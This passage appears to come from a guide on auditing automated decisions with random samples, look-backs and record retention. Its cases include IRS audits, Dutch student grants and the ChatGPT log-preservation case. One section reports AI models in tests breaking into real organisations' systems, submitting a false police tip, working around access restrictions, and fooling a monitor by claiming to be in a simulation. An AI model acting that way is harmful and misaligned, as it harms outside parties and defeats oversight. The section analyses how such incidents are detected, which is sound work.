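D̂ = Σ bᵢYᵢ / Σ bᵢ − Σ (1 − bᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ (1 − bᵢ)

The first method's estimate is too low if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black (bᵢ), those who are Black face more audits, because the formula credits part of their audits to the other group. The second method fits a straight line to the audits against bᵢ and takes its slope as the gap. The slope is too high if, within each race, people with a higher bᵢ face more audits for some other reason, such as income. Elzayn and colleagues found both patterns among about 2.5 million taxpayers whom they matched to North Carolina voter records, most of which state the voter's race, so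 the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

The two estimates of the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, when the IRS audited only 0.54% of taxpayers overall. Black taxpayers were between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), they were between 2.9 and 4.4 times as likely, so the gap is not explained just by more Black taxpayers claiming the credit.

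The researchers had not needed the random audits until this point. But a higher audit rate might reflect more unpaid tax, and operational audits could not show whether it did, because the IRS learns what a taxpayer owed only if it audits the return. This is the selective labels problem again. About three-quarters of the audited EITC returns came through one automated program. The IRS says publicly that it uses the model behind its main program for these audits to find overclaims of refundable credits, which it pays even to people who owe no tax. Records from such a program contain few examples of other kinds of error.

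The researchers pooled 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014, which included returns that no selection program would have chosen. They grouped EITC claimants by how much tax they had underreported and found that the IRS had audited Black claimants more often in every group. They then simulated different ways of choosing the same number of EITC claimants to audit.

Suppose one taxpayer wrongly claims a $3,000 credit for a nephew who lived elsewhere for most of the year. Another appears to qualify for a $1,500 credit only because they hid business income, and owes $8,000 in all once that income is counted. A program that selects returns for overclaimed credits will pick the first taxpayer, and one that selects for all underreported tax will pick the second. In the simulations, selecting for overclaimed credits led to more audits of Black claimants than of others, while selecting for all underreported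 tax led to fewer and found more unpaid tax. The claimants who hid the most income were disproportionately not Black, while the returns of Black claimants more often broke the rules about which children a person can claim.

Much of the disparity therefore came from a policy choice about which errors to pursue. Changing that policy would cost more, since auditing business income is more expensive than sending a letter asking for proof of a child's address. The researchers were less certain about the design of the IRS's model. They found signs that it added to the disparity, but confidentiality rules limited what they could examine and report.

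In September 2023, after the researchers released an early version of the study, the IRS told Congress that it would substantially reduce its postal audits of people claiming the EITC and certain other credits.

The National Research Program checks what taxpayers reported, not what the IRS decided afterwards. When people do not answer an audit letter, the IRS generally disallows the credit they claimed, and some of them will have been entitled to it. To count them, the IRS would have to sample its own refusals, as the states do with unemployment claims.

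### Cervical smears read as negative

A cervical smear that a laboratory reads as negative is close to a pure example of an unflagged decision, because the patient hears that all is well and nobody would otherwise look at the slide again. Under the US rule 42 CFR 493.1274, a supervisor or an experienced technologist must rescreen at least 10% of the cases that technologists read as negative before the laboratory reports those results. The selection must be random but must also include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Each year the laboratory must count the negative smears that rescreening reclassified as abnormal.

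A random tenth of the slides will contain, on average, a tenth of the misses, and the second reader will overlook some of those. In a hypothetical laboratory that reads 50,000 smears a year as negative, 250 of them wrongly, the 5,000 rescreened slides should contain about 25 misses. A second reader who recognises 80% of those would find 20, so the check would protect only 8% of the patients whose smears were misread. The other 230 would still receive a false reassurance.

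Random review works better as a measurement. From 20 misses in a random tenth, the laboratory would estimate 200 in total, with a 95% interval from about 120 to 310, and correcting for the reader's sensitivity would raise the estimate to 250. That is precise enough to notice if the laboratory's misses have tripled, but not to judge one member of staff. A technologist who reads 5,000 negative smears a year would have 500 rescreened, and at the usual rate about two of those would turn out to be misses. A technologist who makes twice as many mistakes would average four, but have a 24% chance of showing two or fewer in any given year.

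The rule also mixes two aims, finding missed disease and estimating how much was missed. Adding high-risk patients finds more disease, but the laboratory can no longer multiply its findings by ten to estimate the total. It would have to record each slide's inclusion probability and weight the results, whereas the regulation requires only a count, with no margin of error. The benefits agency would have the same problem if its managers relied on a 10% check to catch mistakes. If misses are so serious that the agency must catch every one, it has to review every decision or find a better flag.

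### Student grants in the Netherlands

Dutch students who live away from their parents have received a grant about €2,000 a year larger, and some have claimed it while living at home. From 2012 to 2023 the student-grant agency, DUO, used a risk profile to help choose whom to investigate. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), fixed rules gave each student between 0 and 180 points based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents scored higher. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. Staff then followed written instructions to select students for investigation, and inspectors visited homes and spoke to neighbours.

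The profile scored more than 350,000 students. When journalists reported in 2023 that the inspections fell mainly on students with a migration background, nobody had firm figures, because DUO did not record students' origins. Statistics Netherlands later supplied totals by country of birth and origin to Algorithm Audit, a foundation that advises on the use of algorithms.

Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that the profile rated students with a non-European background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent. In the manual selection, staff then chose them for a home visit 6.2 times as often as other students. Even among students the profile rated low risk, those with a non-European background were 1.8 times as likely to be chosen. Much of the disparity therefore arose after the software had finished. The statistics office could not tell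 whether staff were prejudiced, and pointed out that the work instructions could have had the same effect, for example by excluding student residences from visits.

Holstege and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on origin. Their program repeatedly split the 2014 students into groups whose high-risk rates differed, and checked the differences on the fifth of the data it had set aside. It produced three groups.

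| Group | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: university students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2: mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3: more vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Predictably, the program found groups with different rates, since it sorted students by the same three facts that determined the score. The last column is more informative, and producing it required the official statistics. Without them, an auditor would have learned only what DUO already knew, that it scrutinised vocational students who lived near home.

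None of this evidence came from a random sample of students. Algorithm Audit could compare the groups because DUO had a score for everyone, including students it never investigated. To judge how well the profile found misuse, the auditors also needed outcomes, but of the 298,882 students in their data, only the 3,179 whom DUO had reviewed by hand had one. Staff had picked those students partly by risk score, so the auditors could not tell how much misuse the profile missed.

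Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that the minister stopped the profiles as soon as the journalists published, and told DUO to use a random sample in which every student has the same chance of being checked. The government later apologised and set aside €61 million in compensation. DUO could have drawn such a sample much earlier. It was known by 2010 that staff mainly picked vocational students with names that did not sound Dutch, but nobody followed this up.

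The random sample will still depend on the inspectors' judgement, and their record is poor. Students won one in four of the court cases about these grants. Inspectors sometimes relied on vague conversations with neighbours that nobody could correct afterwards, and when there was doubt, the student often lost.

### Posts that people viewed

Social media companies sample views to estimate how much harmful content their moderation misses. Pinterest's system, the earlier example of weighting by risk, is unusually well documented. No law requires Pinterest to use this method, although EU law requires platforms to publish some indicator of their error rate.

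The result, called prevalence, is the share of views that went to forbidden posts, and it doesn't measure how often the software misses such posts. If 10,000 out of ten million views went to forbidden posts, prevalence is 0.1%, whether those views belong to one popular post or to thousands that hardly anyone saw. A company that wants to limit harm has good reason to count views, but an auditor who wants to know how often the software decides wrongly has to sample posts instead.

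Prevalence also covers only one kind of mistake. A post that the software wrongly removes as soon as it appears gets no views, so it cannot enter the sample. A company could therefore improve its published figure by removing more posts of every kind, unless it also reviews a random sample of its removals.

### How the programmes compare

| Programme | Does it measure wrongful refusals or removals? | Does it report a margin of error? | What the person checked has to do |
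|---|---|---|---|
| BAM, payments | Underpayments only | Yes, 95% intervals | Answer questions; perhaps repay money |
| BAM, refusals | Yes | Yes, 95% intervals | Answer questions; perhaps receive money |
| National Research Program | No | Elzayn and colleagues give a range for the racial gap | Go through nearly the whole tax return |
| Smear rescreening | No, it covers negative results only | The rule does not require one | Wait slightly longer for a result |
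| DUO, random checks | No, it covers students who receive the larger grant | Algorithm Audit tested differences in scores, not the results of random checks | Prove where they live, perhaps during a home visit |
| Pinterest's prevalence estimates | No | Calculated, but the levels are confidential | Nothing |

Of the samples in the table, only BAM's refusal samples are designed to find people whom an organisation wrongly turned away. The other programmes arose from concern about lost money, undetected disease or harmful posts, and each samples the decisions where those problems would be hidden. An agency that wants to know about both kinds of error has to draw two samples and should report them with equal prominence.

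### The burden on people who did nothing wrong

Most people in a random sample have done nothing wrong. This hardly matters when the check is a second look at a slide or a post, but it matters a good deal when the check is an audit or a home visit. In the random tax audits that Henderson and colleagues studied, 53% recovered less than $200, and each of those taxpayers still had to account for nearly every line of a return.

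Random audits burden few people. The National Research Program audited about one return in 10,000 each year. Selection by risk affected over fifty times as many taxpayers in 2014, and it fell disproportionately on one racial group. Risk-based audits can also be harsh. About two-thirds of Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) audits take place before the IRS pays the refund, so a family may wait months for money it was counting on. A random draw spreads the inconvenience across all taxpayers, including those with the time and confidence to object if the process is unreasonable.

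Acting on what a random check finds is unfair in a less obvious way. A claimant whom BAM selects at random may have to repay money after an honest mistake, while a neighbour who made the same mistake keeps it. States can hardly ignore an overpayment they have confirmed. But a refused claimant may gain from being selected, so a programme that samples both payments and refusals is easier to defend.

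The benefits agency can keep the burden on claimants small. If it reviews 1,500 of its 980,000 unflagged decisions, someone who receives twelve monthly payments has about a 1.8% chance of selection in a year. Reviewers can settle most cases by checking stored records and asking employers, and contact the claimant only if doubt remains. The agency should continue payments during the review, because the claimant was chosen at random and nothing suggests that the claim is wrong. If a claimant doesn't answer a letter, reviewers should look for other evidence, as BAM's investigators do. Treating a missing reply as proof of an error would punish people who had moved house or could not read the letter, and it would inflate the estimate of errors.

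## Searching old records after a miss comes to light

When a reviewer finds a fault in a sampled decision, the same fault has usually affected other people whose records were not in the sample. In the example record, a check for shared bank accounts had timed out and the agency's software had paid the claim anyway. The agency needs a look-back, which is a search of its old records, to find the other claims that went through without the check.

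### A look-back for the failed bank-account check

1. Define the fault. The agency is looking for decisions in which the shared-account check returned an error and the software paid without a flag. Searching only for time-outs on 9 March would be too narrow. The agency should also decide whether to include errors in other checks, because the same code may have let those claims through too.
2. List every store of records that could contain it. These include the main log, the archive, backups, any logs a supplier holds and the spreadsheet of payments that caseworkers made by hand. The agency notes which dates each one covers. It should search the decision records and not a list of flags, because a fault that stops a check can also stop its flags, as happened with Anthropic's contractor traffic.
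3. Run a cheap first search. The log stores a result for every rule, so one query for "error" returns 6,400 decisions.
4. Review what it returns. A program runs the missing check on all 6,400, using the bank details in force on the day, and finds 90 claims that shared an account with another. Many belong to couples. Caseworkers examine the 90 and find 31 wrong payments.
5. Notify the people affected. Someone may have redirected other people's benefits to their own account, so the agency first contacts claimants who may have lost money.
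6. Report what nobody searched. If the archive begins in October, the agency should state that it can't tell how many earlier claims had the fault.

The first search should err on the side of returning too many claims. Nobody will look again at a claim that the query misses, while a harmless claim among the 6,400 takes only a moment of computing time.

### Checking the search against a sample

The number of cases a search finds is only a minimum, so the agency should compare it with an estimate from its random sample. If the check had failed in 10 of the agency's 1,500 sampled decisions, the estimate for all unflagged decisions would be about 6,500, with a 95% interval from about 3,100 to 12,000. The 6,400 cases the query returned are close to that estimate. If the query had returned only 900, the agency should suspect that the search left out a store or that some records describe the error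 in different words.

The sample can't replace the search because it identifies only 10 of the claimants. It is even less help with the 31 wrong payments, because it had only about a 5% chance of including any of them.

### Anthropic's searches of 2026

Anthropic searched its own records several times in 2026 for harm that its models had done during tests. The records were transcripts, which show what a model read, wrote and did in one run.

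After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic checked whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have had no connection (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Staff began the check on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day had identified three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July and managed to reach two, neither of which had noticed anything.

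The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs, and the three incidents involved six of them. Until then, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A random sample of 5% of the runs would have had about a one in four chance of including at least one of the six.

The first search was quick but incomplete. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant material, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January. An organisation that kept logs for only six months would probably have deleted the record of it by then.

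Starting with a quick search was still reasonable, because three organisations did not know that someone had broken into their systems. But readers could not judge the count of three without knowing which records Anthropic had searched. A follow-up letter from the office of US congressman Greg Casar lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents.

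After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this stage picked out. On 9 September Anthropic reported that the search had found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

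The four do not include an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August from its own tests of Claude. Outside testers hold records too, so a company's list of records to search should include theirs.

### The false tip of 18 July

Less than three weeks after that announcement, Anthropic found another kind of harm. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model used a Philadelphia police website to submit a made-up tip about an unsolved murder.

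Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police said they knew nothing about it until Anthropic notified them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, which showed the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Two days later Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

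Anthropic therefore took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In July, Anthropic had sent notices only three days after finding the incidents. But calling the police as soon as it found the tip would have saved only nine of the 81 days. It could have shortened the other 72 only by checking forms as its models submitted them, or by searching its logs for them much sooner.

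The search of 481 million transcripts may not have included this test, because it covered many but not necessarily all non-cybersecurity evaluations. If it did, the first stage would very probably have passed the transcript on, since the task took place on a web page. Claude may then have judged a false tip less serious than a break-in. Anthropic likewise describes the behaviours in its October report as significantly less severe than the earlier incidents.

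The tip therefore doesn't contradict the September announcement, but it shows how much a search's results depend on the definition of the fault. A thorough search for models that broke into other people's systems can still leave out one that sent the police an invented story through a public form.

The October report covers four kinds of behaviour: Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, but only for cases "identified to date in these categories". Fortune adds that in most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task. Searching for that pattern next time would be better than searching for any of the four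 categories, because it could also find workarounds that nobody has yet listed.

### What the first stage set aside

The first stage of the September search set aside about 471.8 million transcripts, or 98% of the total. Anthropic could ask reviewers to check a random sample of them. The table uses the rule of three to show what Anthropic would learn if the reviewers found no incidents, assuming they never overlook one.

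| Transcripts reviewed | Most incident transcripts that could remain (95% limit) | Chance of finding at least one if there are ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 471,000 | 0.006% |
| 100,000 | about 14,100 | 0.2% |
| 1 million | about 1,400 | 2% |
| 9.2 million | about 150 | 18% |

The last row doubles the number of transcripts that Claude reviewed, and a sample of that size would still miss all ten incidents about four times in five. A 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten would take about 122 million reviews. If there were only one incident, it would take 448 million, which is nearly all the transcripts.

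The known incidents are about this rare, involving seven runs, or one in every 69 million transcripts searched. False alarms would add to the work. If an AI reviewer wrongly reported one harmless transcript in 10,000, staff would have about 920 false reports to check after 9.2 million reviews.

A small sample would be much better at testing whether the first stage recognised internet access, because internet access is far more common than a break-in. Suppose one store of 5 million transcripts records web addresses in a format that the scan can't read. A random sample of 3,000 of the transcripts set aside would include about 32 from that store. Anyone who saw web addresses in them would know that the scan had failed, even if none of the 32 contained an incident. Anthropic could then fix the scan and rerun it on the whole store.

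Claude also rejected nearly all of the 9.2 million transcripts it reviewed, and a sample of those would be more informative. This group is about a fiftieth of the size of the larger one, so if reviewers found no incidents in 100,000 of its transcripts, the upper limit would fall to about 275 incident transcripts, compared with 14,100 for the larger group. An undiscovered incident is more likely to be among them because they contain signs of internet access.

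### How much confidence the search deserves

The design of the first stage is a good reason to trust the result, because a model can't break into an outside system without a connection, and a transcript of a model using the internet will usually contain an address. A fraud score, by contrast, only estimates which claims are suspicious. The scan could still miss a connection if the log had cut off a long output, or if the model had run a program that contacted a website and printed only "done".

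Anthropic also reports that the search found all four known incidents. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four one time in sixteen, so the result is encouraging, but the search may still have missed some. Anthropic knew about the four before it began the search, and all of them came from evaluations built by the same partner. People who did not design the search could test it harder by adding invented incidents of other kinds to a copy of the records and counting how many the search finds.

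According to Anthropic, Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four incidents. This matters because a model writes much of its own transcript. But the company could examine only the incidents its searches had found, and those searches would be less likely to find an incident in which a model hid its actions.

The second stage is harder to assess, because an AI reviewer can believe a model's justifications for its actions. Anthropic tested a separate monitor, also built on Claude, on three of the incidents. In one, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When staff removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. The September search found this incident, so its second stage did better than the monitor. Anthropic could still check for similar failures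 by having Claude review some of the rejected transcripts again without the reasoning.

People can also dismiss a correct warning. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes treated automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use too long. A look-back therefore needs the same second reviews as a random sample.

On this evidence, the 481 million transcripts probably don't contain many more break-ins like the four. The search is much weaker evidence against a single further break-in, particularly one that left no address in its transcript.

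METR may be able to reduce the doubt. Its agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, gives it access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It could define the fault itself and draw its own sample from the transcripts that Anthropic's search excluded.

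## Deciding how long to keep records and what it costs

The benefits agency can review past decisions only if it still has the records, so it has to decide how long to keep them. Storing them costs an agency of this size only a few dollars a month, though managers may object to the price.

### What the benefit records cost

Suppose each decision record takes up 50 kilobytes, which leaves room for a scanned letter or two. A year's 1,000,000 records would then fill 50 gigabytes. Ordinary storage for them would cost about 93 cents a month at the rates in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, or about $1.07 a month with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, at the rates in Priyanka's *S3 cost calculator* (2026).

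The table compares this with the agency's other costs. The storage and file charges use Google's prices, and the rest are assumptions that a real agency would replace with its own figures.

| Cost | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Three years of records, 150 gigabytes | $34 a year |
| Writing and reading files | One million new records; one pass through all three million | $6 a year |
| Reviewers' time | 1,500 reviews of 45 minutes at $50 an hour | $56,250 a year |
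| Security | A tenth of an engineer who costs $130,000 a year | $13,000 a year |
| Privacy risk | A 1% yearly chance of a leak that does $100 of harm to each of 83,000 claimants | $83,000 a year |
| Legal disclosure | Staff spend five minutes removing private details from each of 10,000 records | $42,000 per lawsuit |

A single review costs $37.50, more than storing all three million records for a year. The 1,500 reviews take 1,125 hours, or about eight months of one person's work. The 300 flagged decisions included to keep reviewers alert, together with the second reviews, bring the total to about 1,580 hours.

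In deciding how long to keep records, the agency is mostly weighing privacy risk and exposure to legal disclosure, which both grow with the retention period, against its ability to find old errors. Storage costs also grow, but they are too small to affect the choice. Reviewers' time and most of the security work stay the same however long the agency keeps its records.

The privacy figure is the least certain in the table. If the yearly chance of a leak were 0.1%, the expected harm would be $8,300. The agency also holds much of the same information in its payment system, so deleting old decision records mainly protects former claimants and current claimants' histories.

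### When storage starts to matter

An organisation that runs AI agents may have far more to store. A transcript of one long task can easily reach a megabyte, and 100 million transcripts of that size would fill 100 terabytes. Archive storage is cheaper per gigabyte, but Google charges for every file that a customer moves into the archive or reads from it.

| | 1 million benefit records | 100 million transcripts |
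|---|---|---|
| Total size | 50 gigabytes | 100 terabytes |
| Ordinary storage | $0.93 a month | $1,860 a month |
| Archive storage | $0.06 a month | $110 a month |
| Moving everything to the archive | $50 | $5,000 |
| Time for the saving to repay the move | Nearly five years | Three months |
| Reading everything back | $52 | $9,700 |

The agency would lose money by archiving its records as separate files, because it would pay to move a million small files to save 87 cents a month. Priyanka gives a similar example from AWS, where moving 15 million log files of 50 kilobytes into the cheapest archive costs $750. AWS also bills an extra 40 kilobytes for each file in that archive, according to its *Amazon S3*, which would nearly double the billed size of a benefit record. If the agency combined each day's records into one file, moving a year of records on Google would cost two cents. But to delete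 one claimant's record, the agency would then have to rewrite that whole day's file.

Archiving the transcripts saves about $1,750 a month, but searching the whole archive once costs about $9,700, so archiving saves money only if the organisation runs a full search less than about twice a year. An index makes searches much cheaper. The organisation could keep a one-kilobyte summary of each transcript in ordinary storage, listing the tools the agent called and the addresses it contacted, for under $2 a month in total. If a search of the summaries picked out 2% of the transcripts, about the share that Anthropic's first scan passed on for review, reading those back from the archive would cost $193. But an index covers only what its designers thought to include.

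If reviewers cost $50 an hour, ordinary storage costs as much as the 1,500 reviews once an organisation holds about 250 terabytes, which is 250 million transcripts or 5,000 years of the agency's records. A company that produced 100 million transcripts a month would pass that amount in its third month. If it kept them for three years, its storage bill would level off at about $67,000 a month, or about $11,000 if it moved each transcript to archive storage after a month.

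Cloud prices may also rise. ITPro's *OVHcloud chief issues customer price warning amid surging hardware costs* reports that the head of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, expects memory and storage costs to push prices up in 2027 and 2028. Changes to the company's billing could raise its public cloud customers' costs by up to 22%. A 22% increase would add about $410 a month to the bill for the 100 million transcripts and about 20 cents a month to the agency's bill.

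### Choosing a period from the detection delay

A retention period should be longer than the time it usually takes to discover a fault. Under a six-month limit, Anthropic would have deleted the record of its January incident before discovering the incident in August.

The agency can calculate part of this delay from its sampling plan. Suppose a new fault affects a share q of unflagged decisions, and reviewers check m random unflagged decisions a month. By the rule of three, the number of months they need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example is:

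t ≈ 3 / (mq)

The agency's 1,500 reviews a year come to 125 a month.

| Share of unflagged decisions with the fault | Decisions affected in a year | Months of reviews for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,800 | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 980 | 24 |
| 0.01% | 98 | 240 |

For a fault that affects one decision in 1,000, the agency needs 24 months. It should add three months because reviewers wait 90 days for later evidence, and perhaps another three for the look-back, which makes 30 months in total. If the agency kept records for only six months, with the same 90-day wait, reviewers would have a 31% chance of seeing the fault before the earliest affected records began to be deleted.

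The agency could shorten the retention period by reviewing more decisions. At 250 reviews a month, the 24 months would fall to 12 and the whole period from 30 months to 18, at an extra cost of $56,250 a year. No affordable sample will find the one-in-10,000 fault quickly, and keeping everyone's records for 20 years to catch it would be hard to justify. The agency has to rely on complaints and targeted searches to find faults that rare.

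Past faults provide a second estimate. The agency can calculate how long each fault went undiscovered after the first affected decision, then choose a retention period that covers most of those delays. The average delay would be too short, because long delays leave the most people uncompensated. In the cases described earlier, Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, its filters for contractors were off for about 11 months, and the Dutch student-grant agency used its risk profile for 11 years.

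This method can mislead the agency if it has always deleted its logs after six months. It will struggle to confirm any fault that began more than six months ago, so its list of past faults will contain few delays longer than that, and managers may conclude that six months is enough. To avoid this, the agency could include faults revealed by appeals or other organisations, even if it can no longer reconstruct them. It could also keep a small random share of its records for much longer and see how many old faults turn up there.

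For some records, the agency should count the retention period from the end of the claim rather than the day of the decision. If someone typed in the wrong date of birth when a claim began in 2020, the mistake may affect every payment since. The agency should keep the record of that entry until 30 months after the claim ends, although it can delete most of the monthly payment records sooner.

### What each design can still answer

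The agency doesn't have to choose between keeping a full record and keeping nothing.

| Design | How many misses were there? | Why did a particular decision go wrong? | Who else did the fault affect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every full record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a short record of every decision and the full record of a random share | Yes | Only for the random share | Yes, if the short record shows the fault |
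| Move old records to an archive | Yes | Yes | Yes, but searches are slower and cost more |
| Remove identities | Yes, if enough facts remain to judge the case | Often | It can count the people but not contact them |
| Keep only hashes | No | No | No |
| Keep only totals | Only from reviews already done | No | No |
| Keep full records of flagged decisions only | No | Only for flagged decisions | Only people whose decisions were flagged |

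The short-record design reduces storage the most with the least harm to an audit. If each short record takes one kilobyte and the agency also keeps the full records of a random 5% of decisions, a year's records shrink from 50 gigabytes to 3.5. The full records include about 49,000 unflagged decisions, many more than the 1,500 that reviewers will read. A program must choose the 5% without regard to whether a decision was flagged.

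The usefulness of the short records depends on their fields. If they contain the result of every rule, the agency can still find all 6,400 claims that went through without the shared-account check. If they also identify the source file for each input, it can list every payment that relied on the tax authority's file of 8 March. It can't list the claimants whose landlord's letter contradicted the claim form, because that fault appears only in the letter.

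Keeping full records only of flagged decisions would make the audit impossible. The agency would save about 91 cents a month by storing 20,000 records instead of 1,000,000, but it would delete the evidence on every decision that could be a miss. It would then have to go back to guessing what is in the empty row of its table.

Removing names from records gives people only limited protection. The example claimant earned £780 in January and £800 in February, and a payroll clerk could probably recognise them from those figures alone. Removing the earnings too would protect the claimant but prevent a reviewer from working out the correct payment. A common compromise is to replace each name with a code and lock away the list that matches codes to names. The agency can still use the list to pay arrears, but the records remain personal data under the GDPR.

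The agency can use a stored hash to answer a narrower question than any in the table. If a claimant produces an old decision letter, the agency can check whether anyone has altered it.

Deleting a record also interferes with checking the hash chain, because an auditor can't recompute a link without the record behind it. The agency can avoid this by hashing each record first and putting only that hash in the chain. It should mix a long random number into that first hash and delete the number with the record. Otherwise someone could guess likely payments and earnings, hash each guess and look for a match with the hash left in the chain.

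The agency can use these designs in sequence as records age. It might keep full records for 30 months, then keep a random 5% with identities removed for ten years to compare new models with old ones. It might keep its published totals indefinitely.

### The privacy case for deleting early

Anything an organisation stores can leak, and later managers can use it for purposes nobody mentioned when collecting it. Most stored records will also never help anyone. Reviewers will read only 1,500 of the agency's 980,000 unflagged decisions, and a typical look-back will examine a few thousand more. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger applies this reasoning to chatbots: "You don't retain the data for longer than you need it for."

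Deleting records early can harm the people it is meant to protect. If a fault underpaid 980 claimants by £100 each in a year and the agency had deleted that year's records, the agency would owe £98,000 to people it could no longer identify, and would benefit from having deleted the records of its own error.

An agency that keeps records for a long time can let only auditors read them. This reduces the risk from curious staff, but it protects less against a thief with an administrator's password and does not prevent a court from ordering the agency to hand the records over.

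Keeping records is easiest to justify when an old record could lead to a payment or the reversal of a refusal. It is much harder to justify for private chatbot conversations, because few users would expect to benefit from them years later. In either case, auditing is a reason to keep records for a fixed period based on a calculation, not to keep everything in case it proves useful.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

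In 2025, OpenAI could no longer decide for itself how long to keep ChatGPT conversations. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing it for copyright infringement and wanted the conversations as evidence of how it used their articles. OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*.

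In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set the deleted chats aside or make them anonymous. OpenAI objected that users had asked for their chats to be deleted and that privacy laws around the world allowed them to ask. By May it had not told the court whether it would set the chats aside voluntarily. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. Three days later Wang denied OpenAI's first request to reconsider.

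OpenAI's duty to save new data lasted about four and a half months. It ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides had agreed to and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 listed website domains. OpenAI said in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the Times was still demanding user data from April to September.

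The later dispute over 20 million conversations concerned different data. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded deleted chats, temporary chats and chats from Enterprise customers. It therefore came from conversations that OpenAI had chosen to keep. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business.

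OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed on 10 December, argued that the burden on users' privacy was out of proportion to the case. It called the handover "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a US district court. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) pointed out that its 800 million weekly users share sensitive conversations, files and passwords. The Times replied that no user's privacy was at risk, because the chats would be anonymous and a court order would restrict who could see them. But TechRepublic notes that people can often re-identify anonymous data, and Anderson Kill considers it unclear how thoroughly OpenAI had removed personal details.

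On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders to produce the 20 million conversations. He found that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected text, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. The publishers asked for sanctions in July, alleging that OpenAI had hidden and destroyed evidence, but OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Associated Press's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

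A much smaller random sample could have shown how often ChatGPT reproduced articles. If it did so in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 300,000 conversations would contain about 30 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third. But the publishers were also searching for particular cases, which takes far more records than estimating a rate. Each publisher has to show copying of its own articles, and few or none of the 30 examples might come from any one newspaper.

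The benefits agency could face a similar order if claimants sued over wrongly refused payments. With a short retention period, it would have less to hand over from earlier years, but it would have to stop deleting relevant records once it expected a lawsuit. If its software can only switch deletion on or off for everyone, one lawsuit could force it to keep every claimant's records for years. The agency should build in a way to pause deletion for particular claimants, dates or model versions, and test it in advance. It could then offer a court a narrow set of records at the start, instead of waiting for an order covering all of them.

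## Making someone responsible for acting on the findings

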